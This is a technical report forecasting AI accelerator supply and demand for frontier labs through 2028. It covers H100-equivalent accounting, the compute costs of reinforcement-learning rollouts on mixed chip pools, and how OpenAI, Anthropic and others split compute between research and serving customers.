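# How GPU supply and demand for frontier AI training may shift in the near term

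## What is being forecast, and in what units?

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's GPUs, which grew out of graphics chips, are the most common kind. Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon designs the Trainium. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all of them, and the leaders of most major AI companies say they want more than they can get, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI chips, data centres and models.

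This report forecasts how many accelerators the frontier labs will be able to get from December 2026 to the end of 2028, and what they will use them for. The frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The two questions are linked because a lab that is short of chips has to choose between serving its customers and training its next model, and some chips suit one of those jobs better than the other.

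### Chips, operations and utilisation

Counting chips understates growth in computing power, because each generation is much faster than the last. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The total computing power of those shipments doubled, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (2026), because the newer chips are faster.

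Analysts therefore convert every chip into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used accelerator of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

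The operations are floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single addition or multiplication. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. Without the "per second", FLOP measures a total, such as all the arithmetic that goes into training one model. The highest estimate for any model belongs to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Our World in Data reported in December 2026 from Epoch AI's database, though many of the newest leading models have no estimate at all. Lawmakers use the same unit. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which a general-purpose model takes on extra duties. ("Compute" is the field's word both for computing capacity and for the arithmetic done with it.)

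The total arithmetic a chip does in a given time depends on its peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that speed it reaches on a real job. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 H100e run at 40% utilisation. They perform 100,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 7.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and would need about 137 days to do as much arithmetic as GPT-6 Astra's training took. At 20% utilisation the same job would take nine months, as it would with half as many chips at 40%.

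H100e counts only arithmetic, but a chip's output also depends on its memory and its links to other chips. When a model writes text, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of text generation to 111 benchmark runs on Nvidia chips. In the best fit, the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the limit, but only about 30% of their rated memory speed when memory was the limit. Links matter because large models run on a scale-up domain, a group of accelerators joined closely enough to work almost as one machine. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) counted memory and links as well as arithmetic, and found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year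 in which 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A total in H100e is therefore a fair guide to how much pretraining a fleet can do, but a rougher guide to how much text it can produce.

### From gigawatts to H100-equivalents

Labs rarely disclose how many chips they have. OpenAI has instead disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, which was 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, roughly three times the figure a year earlier. A gigawatt is a billion watts, and 1.9 GW would supply about 1.5 million average American homes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows how to convert power into a number of chips.

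The 1.9 GW could measure IT power, meaning the peak draw of the computers alone, or the power of the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI puts 90% probability on IT power, partly because the other reading would mean OpenAI had surprisingly few chips, just over a million H100e.

Next come the watts per chip. An H100 with its share of the server draws 1,275 watts, and networking and other equipment bring that to about 1,453. The newer GB200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, needs 2,090 watts on the same basis but does the work of 2.53 H100s. OpenAI's purchases probably followed Nvidia's sales, which implies about 1.48 chips of the older Hopper generation (the H100 and its close relative the H200) for every Blackwell. The rest is arithmetic:

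- Power of 1.48 Hoppers and one Blackwell: 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 ≈ 4,240 watts
- Their computing capacity: 1.48 + 2.53 ≈ 4.01 H100e
- Capacity per megawatt: 4.01 ÷ 0.00424 ≈ 945 H100e
- OpenAI's fleet: 1,900 megawatts × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100e

Epoch AI's full model gives a slightly lower figure, 1.74 million, partly because it includes A100s, an older and less efficient chip that the short version leaves out. The 90% range is 1.25 to 2.19 million, which is wide given that OpenAI has disclosed more than any other lab. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud computing spending and the market price per chip-hour, is 1.64 million, so the central figure does not depend on the power disclosure alone.

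The amount of compute that a given power capacity can support depends on the mix of chips. A capacity of 1.9 GW supports 1.3 million H100e if all the chips are H100s, and 2.3 million if they are all GB200s. Converting the gigawatts a company announces for 2028 into compute therefore requires knowing or assuming which chips it will install.

### The stages of a model's life

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) divides a model's life into three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text or other data at very large scale. Post-training then refines it. The part of post-training that has grown most is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model towards those that scored well. One complete attempt is called a rollout. The last stage is deployment,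 when customers use the finished model through a chat window or from their own software.

Inference means running a model to produce output, and it happens both before and after a model is released. During training, it produces material for the model or a successor to learn from, mainly through RL rollouts. At deployment, it answers users. The chips do nearly the same work in both cases, but demand grows for different reasons. Inference at deployment rises with the number of users and how much they ask for, and it brings in revenue as it runs. The amount used in training depends on how much a lab decides to invest in its next model, and it earns nothing until that model is on sale.

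Ord gives two examples, both based on outside reports, of how much training had come to rely on inference by 2025. OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of its predecessor o1, and xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining it. Someone who saw only that a lab's chips were generating text could not tell whether the text was for customers or for a training run.

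Labs' budgets divide compute slightly differently. Research compute is everything a lab uses for experiments, data generation and training, as opposed to serving customers, so it includes inference during training. The final training run, meaning the run or runs that produce the released model, is only one part of research compute. The split of labs' chips between research and serving changes from year to year.

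Inference scaling means letting a model use more compute on each task, for instance by reasoning for longer before it answers. This also raises demand, even if the number of users stays the same. Ord points out that if a model needs 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once.

### Owning, renting and using chips

The company that uses an accelerator is often not the one that owns it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of what they used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) was the first release of its lab-by-lab estimates, and the current versions for the end of 2025 are these:

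| Lab | Where its chips come from | H100e in use (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Allocated by Google | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Allocated by Meta, perhaps with some rented | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
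| SpaceXAI | Mostly its own Colossus sites | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders do not know how the parent companies divide their chips. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but that half also runs Gemini, DeepMind's own model, for corporate customers. Meta needs a large part of its fleet to choose which posts and advertisements to show. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic could each change by 10–25% depending on whether they include the chips that cloud companies use when they sell access to the labs' models. "In use" means available to the lab and switched on, so some of the chips counted may be idle at any given moment.

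A lab can quickly increase its supply by renting chips, even if the world's total supply doesn't change. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee, about 280,000 H100e, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2. SpaceX's own lab had been using the site, so the deal moved existing capacity from one lab to another. The number of chips the labs can get therefore depends on total production and on how many they can bid away from other users, including each other.

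### The lag between sale and use

Estimates of the world's stock of chips mostly start from the revenue of chip companies, which book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership notes that this customer may be a firm that assembles servers. The chip must then be built into a server, shipped to a data centre, installed and tested. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, put its installation time at about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of that year. Technical problems can also lengthen the wait. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 installations for months after cloud companies had received the hardware.

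Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters from a chip's sale to its use, and says that detailed evidence is lacking. The choice of lag matters because sales are growing so fast that a large share of all chips ever sold are only a few months old. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million of those were running if the lag was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two. In a forecast that stops at the end of 2028, most chips sold in the last months of that year will count as sold but not yet usable.

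### Why supply reacts slowly and demand does not

The computing power of the accelerators sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). Today's growth comes from decisions that companies made a year or several years ago, and they can't do much to speed it up at short notice.

Designing a leading chip takes a year or longer before fabrication starts, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. TSMC then needs factory space to make it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch firm, builds the lithography machines that print the finest features on the silicon. Output rises only as fast as the slowest of these, so a new TSMC factory adds little output if the memory makers have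 not expanded too.

The chips then need a building with power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts construction of Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's large site in Texas, at around two years. xAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days, so a determined builder can go much faster, at least on a first phase. Once the roof is on, Epoch AI allows 150 days by default for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If the grid or the on-site turbines can't supply enough electricity, finished chips sit in warehouses.

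Demand can move within a quarter. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, while customers were taking up AI for coding and other long tasks. By the spring of 2026, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) was growing about tenfold a year across the industry, while the capacity to produce them was growing roughly 3.4-fold. Token counts are a loose measure because they lump small, cheap models together with large ones, but the labs' behaviour also suggests that demand was outgrowing capacity. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes Anthropic making its subscribers' sessions use up their limits faster at peak hours, and OpenAI starting to close its video service Sora while its coding assistant drew four million developers a week.

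Supply adjusts slowly whether demand falls or rises. If demand fell in 2027, most of the data centres under construction would still open, and the chips on order would still arrive. If demand kept climbing, a site that takes two years to build would have to break ground by the end of 2026 to open before 2029.

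## Why does reinforcement learning spend so much chip time on inference?

Pretraining uses text that already exists, but in reinforcement learning the model first has to generate its own training text. It generates these rollouts one token at a time, which accelerators do at a small fraction of their peak arithmetic speed. Generating rollouts therefore takes most of the chip time in most of the large RL runs with published figures, although it usually uses less than half of the FLOP.

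### One training step

Many developers who publish their methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, or a close variant. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, expected the leading labs to keep using versions of PPO, an older algorithm that needs a second model to predict rewards. Both algorithms begin by generating rollouts, so the burden on the chips is similar. One GRPO step goes as follows:

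1. The generating chips, which hold a copy of the current model, produce a group of rollouts for each task, anywhere from a few to several hundred.
2. A program, or another model acting as a judge, gives each rollout a score, called the reward.
3. The training software works out each rollout's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the rest of its group: advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.
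4. The training chips adjust the model's weights, the numbers it has learned. Tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely, and tokens in the others less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can push any token's probability.
5. The software copies the new weights to the generating chips.

Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group's mean reward is 0.25 and its standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

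If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update, even though the chips have already spent time generating it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes dropping such groups and generating more until the batch is full. An earlier method, DAPO, generated three times as many prompts as each batch needed, to be reasonably sure of having enough useful ones.

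### Prefill and decoding

A model reads text differently from how it writes it. In the reading phase, called prefill, all the tokens of the prompt already exist, so the chip can process thousands of them together. It fetches each weight from memory once and uses it for all of those tokens, so the chip's arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

The writing phase is decoding. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for every token, and it does very little arithmetic with them each time. Here memory bandwidth sets the pace, meaning the rate at which data moves from the HBM to the processor. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through the case of a 70-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's older A100:

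- The chip can do 312 trillion FLOP per second and read 2 trillion bytes per second. It needs 156 FLOP of work for each byte it reads, or its arithmetic units go idle.
- The weights take up 140 billion bytes, and one token costs 140 billion FLOP, so decoding a single rollout offers 1 FLOP per byte.
- Utilisation is 1/156, or about 0.6%.

The chip works more efficiently when it generates many rollouts at once, because it can read the weights once for all of them. With 64 rollouts, the ratio rises to 64 FLOP per byte, still less than half of what the A100 needs. Each rollout also has its own KV cache, a stored record of the text so far, which the chip must read for every new token. Batching does little to reduce these reads per token, and the caches grow as the rollouts get longer.

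Real deployments can fall well short of the textbook ratio. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) describes a case on Nvidia's H20, which has high memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed. With a batch of 64, decoding did about 11 FLOP per byte, while the chip needs 74 to keep its arithmetic units fully busy. Even with the memory running at 80% of its rated speed, arithmetic utilisation is only 12%. An H100 needs about 590 FLOP per byte at 8-bit precision, so by the same formula this job would use only about 1.5% of its peak arithmetic speed. For Alibaba's Qwen3, *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that decoding moves roughly 100 times as many bytes per FLOP as prefill does.

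Agents need a lot of both prefill and decoding. A coding agent that runs tests has to prefill the error messages before it can decode its next action, and it may do this dozens of times in one rollout.

### From FLOP to chip time

Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters, the weights that the model uses for that token. In many large models, these are only a fraction of all the weights. Each active weight requires one multiplication and one addition, which gives the 2. The update takes about 6N per token: 2N to run the rollout through the model again, and 4N to work out how each weight should change. Generation therefore accounts for 2N of the 8N total, or a quarter of the FLOP.

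Dividing by utilisation turns this into chip time. With 5% for generation and 40% for the update, both of them illustrative figures, the sum is:

- Generation: 2N ÷ 0.05 = 40N
- Update: 6N ÷ 0.40 = 15N
- Generation's share of chip time: 40 ÷ 55 ≈ 73%

If the software discards half the rollouts before the update, the chips generate two tokens for every one they train on. Generation then takes 4N of 10N FLOP, or 40%, and 80 of 95 parts of the chip time, or 84%. If the software keeps only one rollout in three, generation takes 50% of the FLOP and 89% of the chip time.

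The result depends heavily on the utilisation of generation. This table keeps the update at 40%:

| Utilisation during generation | Generation's share of chip time | The same, with half the rollouts discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 93% |
| 5% | 73% | 84% |
| 10% | 57% | 73% |
| 20% | 40% | 57% |

With no discards, generation takes more than half the time whenever its utilisation is less than a third of the update's.

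Measured utilisations are hard to find. The widely used open framework veRL reports them for weight updates but not for rollouts, as *Planner-R1* (2025) points out. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) reports 3.3% to 10% on a single H100, a range that includes the illustrative 5%, but its models are small audio models. Generation's share of chip time also depends on the 40% utilisation for updates, and would fall from 73% to 57% if updates ran at 20%.

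### How developers divide their chips

The number of chips that developers assign to each job is a more direct guide. The Olmo 3 team trained its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with 20 servers of H100s for generation and 8 for the update. Even so, the training servers sat idle 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts. In a typical run a step lasted 1,000 seconds, and the update took 125 of them. Counting only the time when the training chips were busy, *Olmo 3* puts the compute for inference at about 5 times that for training, and at about 14 times for the 7-billion-parameter model. (The arithmetic that gives 14 for the smaller model would give 10 for the larger one, so the 5 may be too low.)

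Two larger runs also used more GPUs for inference than for training. To train its Beam model, the AI company Reflection processed more than 80 million rollouts, with up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for inference, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a run at Alibaba on more than 3,000 GPUs, with five used for inference for every one used for training. Results from two small runs in 2026 were mixed. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes using twice as many GPUs for inference as for training, while *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), which trains a model to operate a desktop computer, used three times as many for training as for inference.

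| Run | Training | Generating | Generating share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba production run (Gao and colleagues) | 1 part | 5 parts | 83% |
| Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | 1,920 GPUs | 8,576 GPUs | 82% |
| Olmo 3 7B (*Olmo 3*) | 2 servers | 7 servers | 78% |
| Olmo 3 32B (*Olmo 3*) | 8 servers | 20 servers | 71% |
| Instella-MoE (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*) | 8 GPUs | 16 GPUs | 67% |
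| Desktop agent (*Mage-VL-Cowork*) | 24 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 25% |

The desktop agent is probably an exception because its rollouts spend much of their time waiting for ordinary software to respond. That run used 70 CPU machines to host 1,120 simulated desktops, alongside only 32 GPUs.

Generation also takes most of the time when training coding agents, but its share is smaller. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that decoding took nearly 70% of the time in an RL step. When Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software engineering tasks, generation took 54%. The update took 23%, and setting up the environments, the isolated computers in which the agent works, took 15%. When some environments failed, the average step grew from 366 seconds to 513.

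### Waiting for the longest rollouts

In synchronous RL, every rollout in the batch has to finish before the update starts, and the next batch cannot start until the new weights arrive. This wastes a lot of chip time because rollouts vary widely in length. In Beam's training, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, and about 2% took over an hour. In one in five training steps, at least one rollout took more than six hours.

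Adding chips does not solve this, because a single rollout still decodes one token after another. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II: ROLL Flash*, derive an upper limit on the time per step. Take R rollouts and K workers (a worker is a chip or a group of chips), with an average generation time g and training time t per rollout, and let L be the time of the longest possible rollout. The limits are:

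- Synchronous: (R/K) × (g + t) + L
- Asynchronous: (R/K) × (g + t) + L/(a + 1)

In the second line, a is the number of updates by which the generating model may lag behind the model being trained. If the first term is 10 minutes and the longest rollout takes 20, the synchronous limit is 30 minutes, and doubling the number of chips only lowers it to 25. Asynchronous training with a lag of one update lowers it to 20 with the original chips, if the developer divides them well between generation and training.

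Asynchronous RL gets this gain by running both jobs at once on separate pools of chips, an arrangement engineers call disaggregated. The generating pool starts a new rollout whenever one finishes, and the training pool takes completed rollouts as they arrive. Lu and colleagues measured speedups of up to 2.24 times on tasks with checkable answers and 2.72 times on agent tasks, using the same number of GPUs.

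Generating chips can also save compute by refilling each slot in a batch as soon as its rollout finishes. If a chip waits for the whole batch instead, the slots freed by short rollouts stay empty until the longest one ends. Olmo 3's rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens with a maximum of about 32,000, so waiting would have wasted up to 54% of the compute. The team refilled slots immediately. It also loaded new weights while rollouts were still in progress, which made generation up to four times faster on the same hardware.

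Using separate chips for generation and training can leave the training chips idle if the two don't run asynchronously. *RolloutPipe* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a synchronous system with separate pools and found the training chips idle for 47–52% of the time. GRPO cannot train on a rollout until its whole group has scores, because the advantage depends on the group's mean, but many groups finish long before the batch does. In one case the first group was ready after 200 seconds and the last after 400. *RolloutPipe* shortened the step by 31–42% by passing each group on as soon as it was complete and concentrating the generating chips on the groups next in line. The training data stayed fully up to date, but the test covered only a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

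Another way around the problem is to keep one pool of GPUs and switch it between inference and training. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which the agents' tools and environments keep running while the GPUs train. After training, unfinished rollouts resume with the new weights.

### The cost of stale data

A rollout that lasts six hours begins under one version of the model and ends under a much later one. In Beam's training, the sampled tokens were on average five versions old when the trainer used them. The basic algorithm assumes that rollouts come from the current model. If they come from an older version, the update pushes the weights in a slightly wrong direction, and a large enough mismatch can make training unstable.

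Developers correct for this by weighting each token by how likely the current model is to produce it relative to the older version, and they cap the weight. Most also limit the lag. The system of Gao and colleagues abandons any rollout that began more than one version ago. Raising the limit to two versions sped up learning at first but slowed it slightly later, and even with a limit of six, the average step was at most 1.22 times faster. Beam's developers instead set a deadline for each type of task and discarded rollouts that missed it. Both rules increase the share of generated text that never contributes to an update.

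The harm seems small within such limits. Lu and colleagues found that asynchronous training with corrections matched the final performance of synchronous training. Most of the controlled comparisons use small models and fairly short runs, so Beam's results add useful evidence. Beam's average lag was five versions, and its scores on held-out tests still rose steadily through the run.

Asynchrony does not eliminate idle time. In Alibaba's production run, which had five generating GPUs for each training GPU, the training GPUs still spent up to 62% of an iteration waiting for rollouts.

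### Matching chips to the work

Once the pools are separate, they can contain different chips. Gao and colleagues compared two that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, both from the same generation as the H100:

| | H20 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, trillion FLOP per second | 148 | 989.5 |
| HBM capacity | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second |
| Links within a server | 900 GB per second | 400 GB per second |
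| Relative cost | 1 | 2.85 |

Six H20s cost about as much as two H800s. Together, the six H20s have 3.6 times the memory bandwidth of the two H800s but only 45% of the arithmetic speed. The researchers ran an 8-billion-parameter model on both sets. On FrozenLake, a game with 20 to 100 turns, prefill dominates because the model keeps reading new observations, and the H800s finished in as little as 53% of the H20s' time. On maths problems with few turns and long chains of reasoning, the work is mostly decoding, and the H20s finished in 49% to 79% of the H800s' time.

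The RollArt system sends each type of task to the chips that suit it. The environments run on CPU servers, and an on-demand cloud service runs the judge models. In an earlier set-up, four GPUs reserved for a judge had averaged 7.4% utilisation. To isolate the effect of the chip mix, the researchers kept training on 32 H800s and tried three equal-cost pools of chips for generation. A mix of 64 H800s and 24 H20s was 1.12 to 1.37 times faster than 72 H800s, and 1.30 to 1.68 times faster than 208 H20s. The all-H20 pool was slowest because many agent tasks require frequent prefill.

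The whole system cut the time per step by a factor of 2.05 compared with an improved synchronous system, and by a factor of 1.31 compared with AReaL, an earlier asynchronous system. The researchers wrote their own versions of both of those systems, so the comparison of chip pools is probably more reliable.

*AREAL-HEX* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the same two chips but put all the generation on H20s and all the training on H800s. Its scheduler shifts chips between the two jobs until both take equally long, and finds the best way to split the model within each pool. At rental prices of $1.85 an hour for an H20 and $5.28 for an H800, generating a token cost 2.72 times as much on an H800 as on an H20, while training on a token cost 3.12 times as much on an H20 as on an H800. For the same budget, the mixed pool processed 1.31 to 1.50 times as many tokens per second as H800s alone,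 and 2.29 to 2.76 times as many as H20s alone.

These results favour the H20 for rollouts more clearly than RollArt's do, partly because every test was on mathematical reasoning, which requires a lot of decoding. Another reason may be the memory bandwidth of the H800s, which Yan and colleagues list as only 2 terabytes per second. The models were also small, at 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

A pool can also mix chips from different makers. In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) generated rollouts on H800s, Huawei's A910X and the BI-V150 from Iluvatar CoreX, another Chinese chip company. Training stayed on H800s. The paper's prices help explain why such a mix can work. The three chips are within about 13% of each other in arithmetic per dollar, but the A910X has 1.7 times and the BI-V150 2.2 times the H800's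 memory bandwidth per dollar.

A chip that starts with many short rollouts ends up with a few long ones, and its output falls. The CadenceRL system moves long rollouts off a chip and replaces them with shorter ones until new tasks run out. It then gathers the remaining long rollouts on the chips best suited to them, in this case the H800s. With an 8-billion-parameter model on mixed pools, this produced up to 48% more tokens per second than the best rival system and cut the time 95% of rollouts took to finish by up to 64%. Adding H800s made the pool faster but lowered the number of tokens per dollar, and the pool with no H800s was the most economical.

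### Memory and the size of the model

Generating rollouts takes enough memory to hold all of the model's weights, even if the model uses only a fraction of them for each token, plus the KV caches of all the rollouts in progress. Large models are therefore split across several chips, which exchange data for every token they produce. This exchange is many times slower between scale-up domains than within one, so a model is cheapest to run if it fits inside one domain with plenty of memory to spare.

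Suppose a model's weights take up 500 GB and each long rollout needs 10 GB of cache. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of HBM, which leaves room for 14 rollouts. Nine such servers, with 72 chips, hold nine copies of the weights and 126 rollouts. If the same 72 chips formed a single domain, they would need only one copy of the weights and could hold 526 rollouts. Each read of the weights would then serve far more rollouts, so each token would take less chip time.

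Domains vary widely in how much memory they have. Servers with eight Nvidia H100, H200 or B200 chips have 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of HBM. The GB200 NVL72, a rack in which 72 chips form one domain, has about 14 terabytes, and a 256-chip pod of Google's TPUv7 has about 50. A model with 6 trillion parameters at one byte each would fit in the NVL72 and leave more than half of the memory for caches, but it would need at least ten H100 servers. Patel and AJ expected the NVL72's larger shared memory to allow more rollouts per problem, longer agent tasks and larger judge models.

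This limits how labs train models as well as how they serve customers. Spreading a model across many servers is less of a problem in pretraining, which processes millions of tokens at a time and can overlap much of the communication with arithmetic, than in RL, which has to run the model token by token. A lab could therefore pretrain a model that it lacks the chip time to improve with much RL.

The limit comes from cost, and engineering can loosen it. DeepSeek spread the decoding of its V3 model over 320 GPUs in 40 servers, far more than a single domain of that hardware contains. RL can also use slower generation than customers would accept, although slow rollouts mean fewer updates fit into a training run of a few months. RL needs fewer chips than a popular product does, so a lab may be able to train a larger model on the first racks of a new system before it has enough racks to offer that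 model to all its users.

### What this changes in the chips a lab wants

Pretraining and weight updates still need fast networks because the training chips have to combine their results at every step, which moves large amounts of data between them. The scheduler in AReaL-Hex therefore reserves the best-connected chips for training and those with the most memory bandwidth for rollouts.

The chips that generate rollouts can use slower connections to the trainer, because they send back text and receive a new copy of the weights after each update. RollArt took 9 seconds to copy the 61 GB of weights of a 32-billion-parameter model to another cluster over a fast network and 30 seconds over a slower one, but it hid most of the delay by letting rollouts continue during the transfer. Weight transfers can still take a significant share of the total time. They took 13.5% in AReaL-Hex's mixed pool,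 where the link between the two types of chip was slow, compared with 1.9% on H800s alone.

A lab can run rollouts on chips that it would not choose for pretraining, including older chips and chips at another site. It can also use the chips that serve its products when demand is low, because companies have to own or rent enough capacity for their busiest hours. Patel and AJ knew of at least one lab in 2025 that was generating training data on inference clusters when customers weren't using them fully.

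Older chips and memory-rich chips are not interchangeable, though. An H20 has more memory and bandwidth than an H100, and can be the better chip for decoding despite its slower arithmetic. An eight-chip H100 server is useful for rollouts from a model that fits in its 640 GB, but is an expensive way to run a model with several trillion parameters. Long agent tasks also need more arithmetic, because each new observation requires prefill. The number of old chips that a lab can usefully move to RL will depend on the size of its next models and how much its agents have to read.

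## What do AI labs use their compute for?

In the years with usable figures, OpenAI and Anthropic spent about half or more of their compute on research and training, and the rest on serving customers. At the three companies with estimates, the final training runs of released models took less than a quarter of the research budget. Most of these figures are in dollars because they come from company accounts and investor documents. A dollar buys more computation on some jobs than on others, so shares of spending may differ from shares of computation.

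### Research and serving

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press-reported figures that OpenAI gave investors that September. These included $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized" over several years, meaning that the accounts spread a larger bill over time. Epoch AI guessed a two-year schedule, which puts the full research bill at $2 billion and total spending at $6.8 billion. Training and research, which together make up research and development (R&D), account for $5 billion of that, or 74%. The R&D share would be 80% with a four-year schedule and 69% if only the $1 billion were counted, so the guess has little effect on the result.

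The documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, such as Copilot, so the split covers OpenAI's own spending and not all use of its models.

Inference accounted for roughly half of compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, though *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts it at 40% for OpenAI. OpenAI reportedly kept 33% of its revenue after paying for inference. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that implies an inference bill of about $8.8 billion, according to the same article. Free users accounted for 40–50% of that bill.

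OpenAI's audited accounts fit the lower figure slightly better. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports $19.18 billion of R&D expenses and $7.5 billion in cost of revenue, which TechSpot linked mainly to inference. The R&D total includes salaries, so the payments to Microsoft are a better guide. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025 and booked $10.59 billion of that (62%) as R&D and $6.05 billion as cost of revenue. But OpenAI also had other suppliers, and the $6.05 billion may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which isn't spending on compute. An R&D share of 50% to 60% seems the safest estimate for 2025.

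The figures for Anthropic in 2025 come from press reports of its projections that December. Epoch AI counted the reported $4.1 billion for training models as R&D compute and calculated $2.7 billion for inference from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. R&D is therefore 60% of the combined total.

Anthropic has since published a prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, which makes it possible to check the 2025 total. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a private-company research firm, gives $4.4 billion of compute and infrastructure expense for the first nine months of 2025. A full-year total of $6.8 billion would require about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter. That estimate is plausible, since Anthropic spent about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

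The prospectus also breaks down the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went to R&D, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The R&D share appears to have risen since 2025, but the two years may not be comparable. Serving customers cost under $3 billion, or less than 18% of Anthropic's revenue in that half-year, while the 2025 estimate put inference at 60% of revenue. More efficient models could explain part of the drop, and so could a narrower definition of serving customers.

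| Lab and period | R&D compute | Serving | R&D share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5bn | $1.8bn | 74% | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, 2025 | not separately known | $7.5–8.8bn | about 50–60% | Zitron; Sevilla and colleagues |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 60% | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9bn | under $3bn | over half | Downing |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142m | $38m | 79% | Epoch AI |
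| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 95% | Epoch AI |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their figures come from their prospectuses and are more reliable than most of the others. But both companies had few paying customers, and a lab with little usage to serve will have a high R&D share whatever its plans.

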